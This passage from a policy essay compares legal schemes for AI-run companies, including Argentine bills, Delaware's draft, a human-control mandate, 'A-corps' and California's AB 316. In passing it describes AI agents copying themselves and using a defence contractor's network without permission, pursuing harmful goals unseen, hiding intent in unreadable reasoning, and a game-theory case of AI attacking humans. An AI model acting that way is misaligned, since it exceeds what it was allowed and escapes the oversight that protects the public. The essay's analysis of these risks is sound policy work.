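Under the bill, the legal person is the company and the AI remains its tool. The news agency EFE is therefore inaccurate when it describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI, in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies inspectorate, says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that media coverage makes the project sound bigger than it is. Experts in the EFE report call the bill a plan for a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Their concern about responsibility is reasonable, because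 a registered human who needn't understand or control the software is close to the paid stand-in of ordinary company law.

Milei has said that companies would have to disclose the people who ultimately own them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. If Tidewell were an Argentine company, this rule would identify its owner, which Delaware's draft might not do. But a DAO without human shareholders may have no human owner to disclose.

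The government defended the bill in a Senate committee on 24 June. One official said the state would stop presuming that it knows better than private people how to organise their businesses, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The session ended without a committee report, and the bill had not become law by late September.

### A rival Argentine bill with a responsible human

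Another Argentine bill comes much closer to requiring an accountable human. The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would allow companies to operate through AI without employees. But under "human attribution", one of its guiding principles, every company would need at least one responsible, identifiable human who lives in Argentina.

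Under the bill, an automated company must always have a compliance officer, who answers for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stays vacant for 30 days, the owners lose their limited liability for obligations that arise during the vacancy. Managers and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy must pay those debts themselves. German law also gives shareholders a role when a GmbH has no managing director, but this bill can make them personally liable for the company's debts.

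Riskier or larger automated companies must carry insurance, and all of them must keep records that let an auditor reconstruct important decisions. Each year, the authorities can audit up to 5% of the companies registered under a simplified procedure, chosen at random or by risk. At that rate a company would wait 20 years on average for an audit, so the effectiveness of the audits depends heavily on which companies the authorities choose.

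The bill's main weakness is that it makes the officer answer for the AI system without requiring that he be able to switch it off or see its records. Tidewell's owner could hire a man in Buenos Aires, keep the passwords and leave him with the liability. If he resigned, she could replace him within 30 days and keep her own protection.

### Hoel and Aguirre: a human with real control

In December 2026 Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed requiring human control of companies. As Markovic describes their paper, every company that registers or operates in a jurisdiction would need at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. A national registry would also give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, that can be traced to a human supervisor.

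Their best argument is that an AI-run company has no human managers to send to prison. Human managers who consider breaking the law have to weigh the profit against a possible fine and the chance that somebody goes to jail. An AI-run company risks only a fine or, at worst, dissolution, so it could profit from crimes that would deter its human-run competitors.

The problem gets worse when AI-run companies can be copied. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of them registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and trading in the United States or the EU. When an authority takes action against one, the group files court challenges, moves its money to sister companies and registers new ones. Corporate guilt would also be hard to prove, because the evidence of intent could be spread across millions of documents of machine reasoning. Hoel and Aguirre want to ban reasoning that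 people can't read. Delaware's presumptions would deal with part of the same problem more easily, because a court could infer intent without reading the reasoning.

One possible reply, from *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), is that AI-run companies already have an off-switch because the state that creates a company can dissolve it. Dissolution works against a single company with assets in the country, but it doesn't stop the software, which can register another company the same week. Delaware's draft is better on this point because it combines dissolution with a duty to be able to terminate the agent.

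The prison argument also applies only to some wrongs. Human managers don't go to jail for late payments, careless stock orders or most unfair dismissals, so requiring a human in charge would deter these mainly by putting her money and reputation at risk. The case for a mandate is strongest for fraud, dangerous products and other serious crimes.

"Real control" needs a definition, or the human will be a stand-in. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from accepting money for the role. Australian company law offers a starting point. Blycha and colleagues quote its definition of an officer, which includes anyone with "the capacity to affect significantly the corporation's financial standing". This definition depends on what a person can do, so it would probably cover an owner who holds the agent's passwords and the bank account, even if she never uses them.

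The public seems to share some of their concerns. In a June 2026 poll cited by the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. However, the poll was about AI itself, not companies run by it. Such a company is an ordinary legal person that uses AI, so the bans on AI personhood in at least four American states would not stop it.

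### Owned by humans, run by AI

Giving every agent the equivalent of a licence plate requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins, which Arbel and colleagues think is much harder than it sounds. They imagine an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies bring in models from other companies, some of which soon disappear, and together the systems end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether they are one agent, 17 or more, and therefore what to register or punish.

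Arbel and colleagues would attach the identity to a company instead. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners must be identifiable humans, and changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which it could use to grant limited permissions to other agents. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. A supplier could therefore trace an order to the A-corp and its owner, however many copies of the AI had worked on it.

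They call this link to a human "thin" identity. The owner could face liability for harm she could reasonably have prevented. But they argue that this will not be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human sees and will sometimes pursue harmful goals without telling anyone. The law therefore also has to influence the agents themselves, which requires "thick" identity, a stable group of systems with coherent goals that responds to penalties.

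They argue that an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If an A-corp's assets pay for the harm it causes, its managers have a reason to take care and to share control only with systems that share their goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and disappear, leaving the better organised ones. The argument requires only that an AI behave as if it had goals and tried to keep the means to achieve them, not that it be conscious.

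That is a lot to expect of today's agents. Neither the early version of Anthropic's shop agent nor the café agent in Stockholm managed its money carefully for the long term. Newer agents may do better, but in the meantime customers and suppliers would bear the losses from the mistakes of A-corps that fail. Competition rewards companies that hide harm as well as those that avoid it, and an A-corp with only $10,000 to lose has little reason to avoid causing $1 million of damage.

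The traceable certificate would be useful even if the theory about incentives is wrong, because it would show which company an agent acted for and who owned that company. Neither the AI Act nor Delaware's draft guarantees that information.

### Would strict rules drive the business abroad?

John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership developing the AIC framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that the technology for autonomous commerce already exists and prohibition won't stop it. In their view, if the United States offers no legal form that makes this commerce accountable, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, whereas a legal form at least gives an injured person somebody to sue.

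Both have an interest in the project, since Nay's firm could gain business from it and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez calling a new type of company "a huge benefit" to those revenues. LoPucki warned about this competition for fees.

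A business can easily move its registration, and the Clearview case showed how hard it is to collect a fine from abroad. But like the GDPR, a mandate could apply to any business that serves local customers, wherever it is registered. If payment companies had to refuse any business without a verified accountable human, Tidewell's owner would gain nothing by moving its registration to the Marshall Islands. Hoel and Aguirre suggest changing international anti-money-laundering standards to cut such companies off from banks. This would work less well against businesses that earn and spend only cryptocurrency.

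A new legal form can also reduce accountability. Milei cites a 2023 American case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a court found that it could treat a DAO as a general partnership, so its members could be personally liable for its debts. Milei sees this as a flaw in the law that discourages innovation. But the ruling also gave people who had lost money individual members to sue, and a new type of company with limited liability would remove that option.

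The proposal from Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez is fairly strict, with capital requirements, disclosures and a duty to be able to stop the agent. Their argument therefore counts against a ban on AI-run companies, but much less against requiring a named human. An owner who would accept all of Delaware's conditions is unlikely to move abroad just to avoid naming someone.

### The argument for AI rights

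Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the three people who proposed A-corps, argue in separate work that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. These are mainly business rights, such as the rights to make contracts and own property.

The argument uses game theory and concerns future AI systems that are powerful and have goals of their own. Suppose humans and such a system can each attack the other or leave it alone. In an invented example, peace is worth 2 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 if neither had attacked.

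Rights to trade could change this. If contracts and property make peace worth 4 to each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner, which is worth only 3. They may still fight if each expects the other to attack, but peace becomes stable once both expect it. An AI system without rights has no such reason to cooperate, since humans can take whatever it earns.

But an AI system could also use its property to pay for an attack. If its wealth raised the value of a surprise attack from 3 to 5, attacking would again be its better choice. Rights therefore help only if they increase the gains from trade faster than they increase the system's power to do harm, and nobody can measure that yet. The argument also has little to do with an agent that orders kettles and couldn't attack anyone on that scale.

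A law can give AI systems rights and still require an accountable human. In an A-corp, AI managers control property and contracts, but a human owns the company. AI rights conflict with the requirement only if an AI system can own a business outright and no human can close it.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, a narrower law in force since 1 January 2026, already applies to AI-run businesses. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own. Markovic notes that this covers part of what Hoel and Aguirre want.

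A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Blycha and colleagues read the decision as directly refusing to treat an AI system as a separate legal person.

AB 316 applies to any kind of AI use, so it would cover a stock-ordering agent that the AI Act barely regulates. But it removes only one defence. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was to blame. The defendant will often be the company, since the company used the AI. If Tidewell moved to California, its owner couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent, but she could still argue that the company is responsible instead of her.

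The table compares these designs with the AI Act. It leaves out AI rights, which by themselves say nothing about a responsible human.

| Design | Is a human identified? | Can that person intervene? | Who bears the consequences? | Does it reach businesses abroad? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not publicly; the company assigns an overseer | Yes, for high-risk uses from December 2027 | The company | Yes, on paper | National authorities and the AI Office |
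| Delaware draft | A representative and a contact person, but perhaps not the human owner | The owning company must be able to stop the agent; the named people need not be | The AIC, then probably the company that owns it | No; applicants must be Delaware companies | A committee before entry, an administrator afterwards |
| Argentine government's bill | Yes, a DAO's administrators | They can sign for it; no stated duty to be able to stop the software | Mainly the company; administrators for misconduct | Mainly companies formed in Argentina | The companies authorities, with limited access to code |
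| Rival Argentine bill | Yes, a resident of Argentina | Not necessarily | The named person, insurers of larger firms, and owners who tolerate a vacancy | Partly; DAOs active in Argentina need a local contact | Audits of up to 5% of simplified companies a year |
| Hoel and Aguirre | Yes | Yes, through "real control" | The named person, and developers of opaque agents | Any company operating in the country, though the legal limits are unsettled | A national registry |
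| A-corps | Yes, the owners | The owner grants the certificate; AI managers run the company | The company, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm | Depends on which countries adopt the form | A public registry and digital certificates |
| California's AB 316 | No | Not required | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Only if a court can hear the claim | Nobody, until someone sues |
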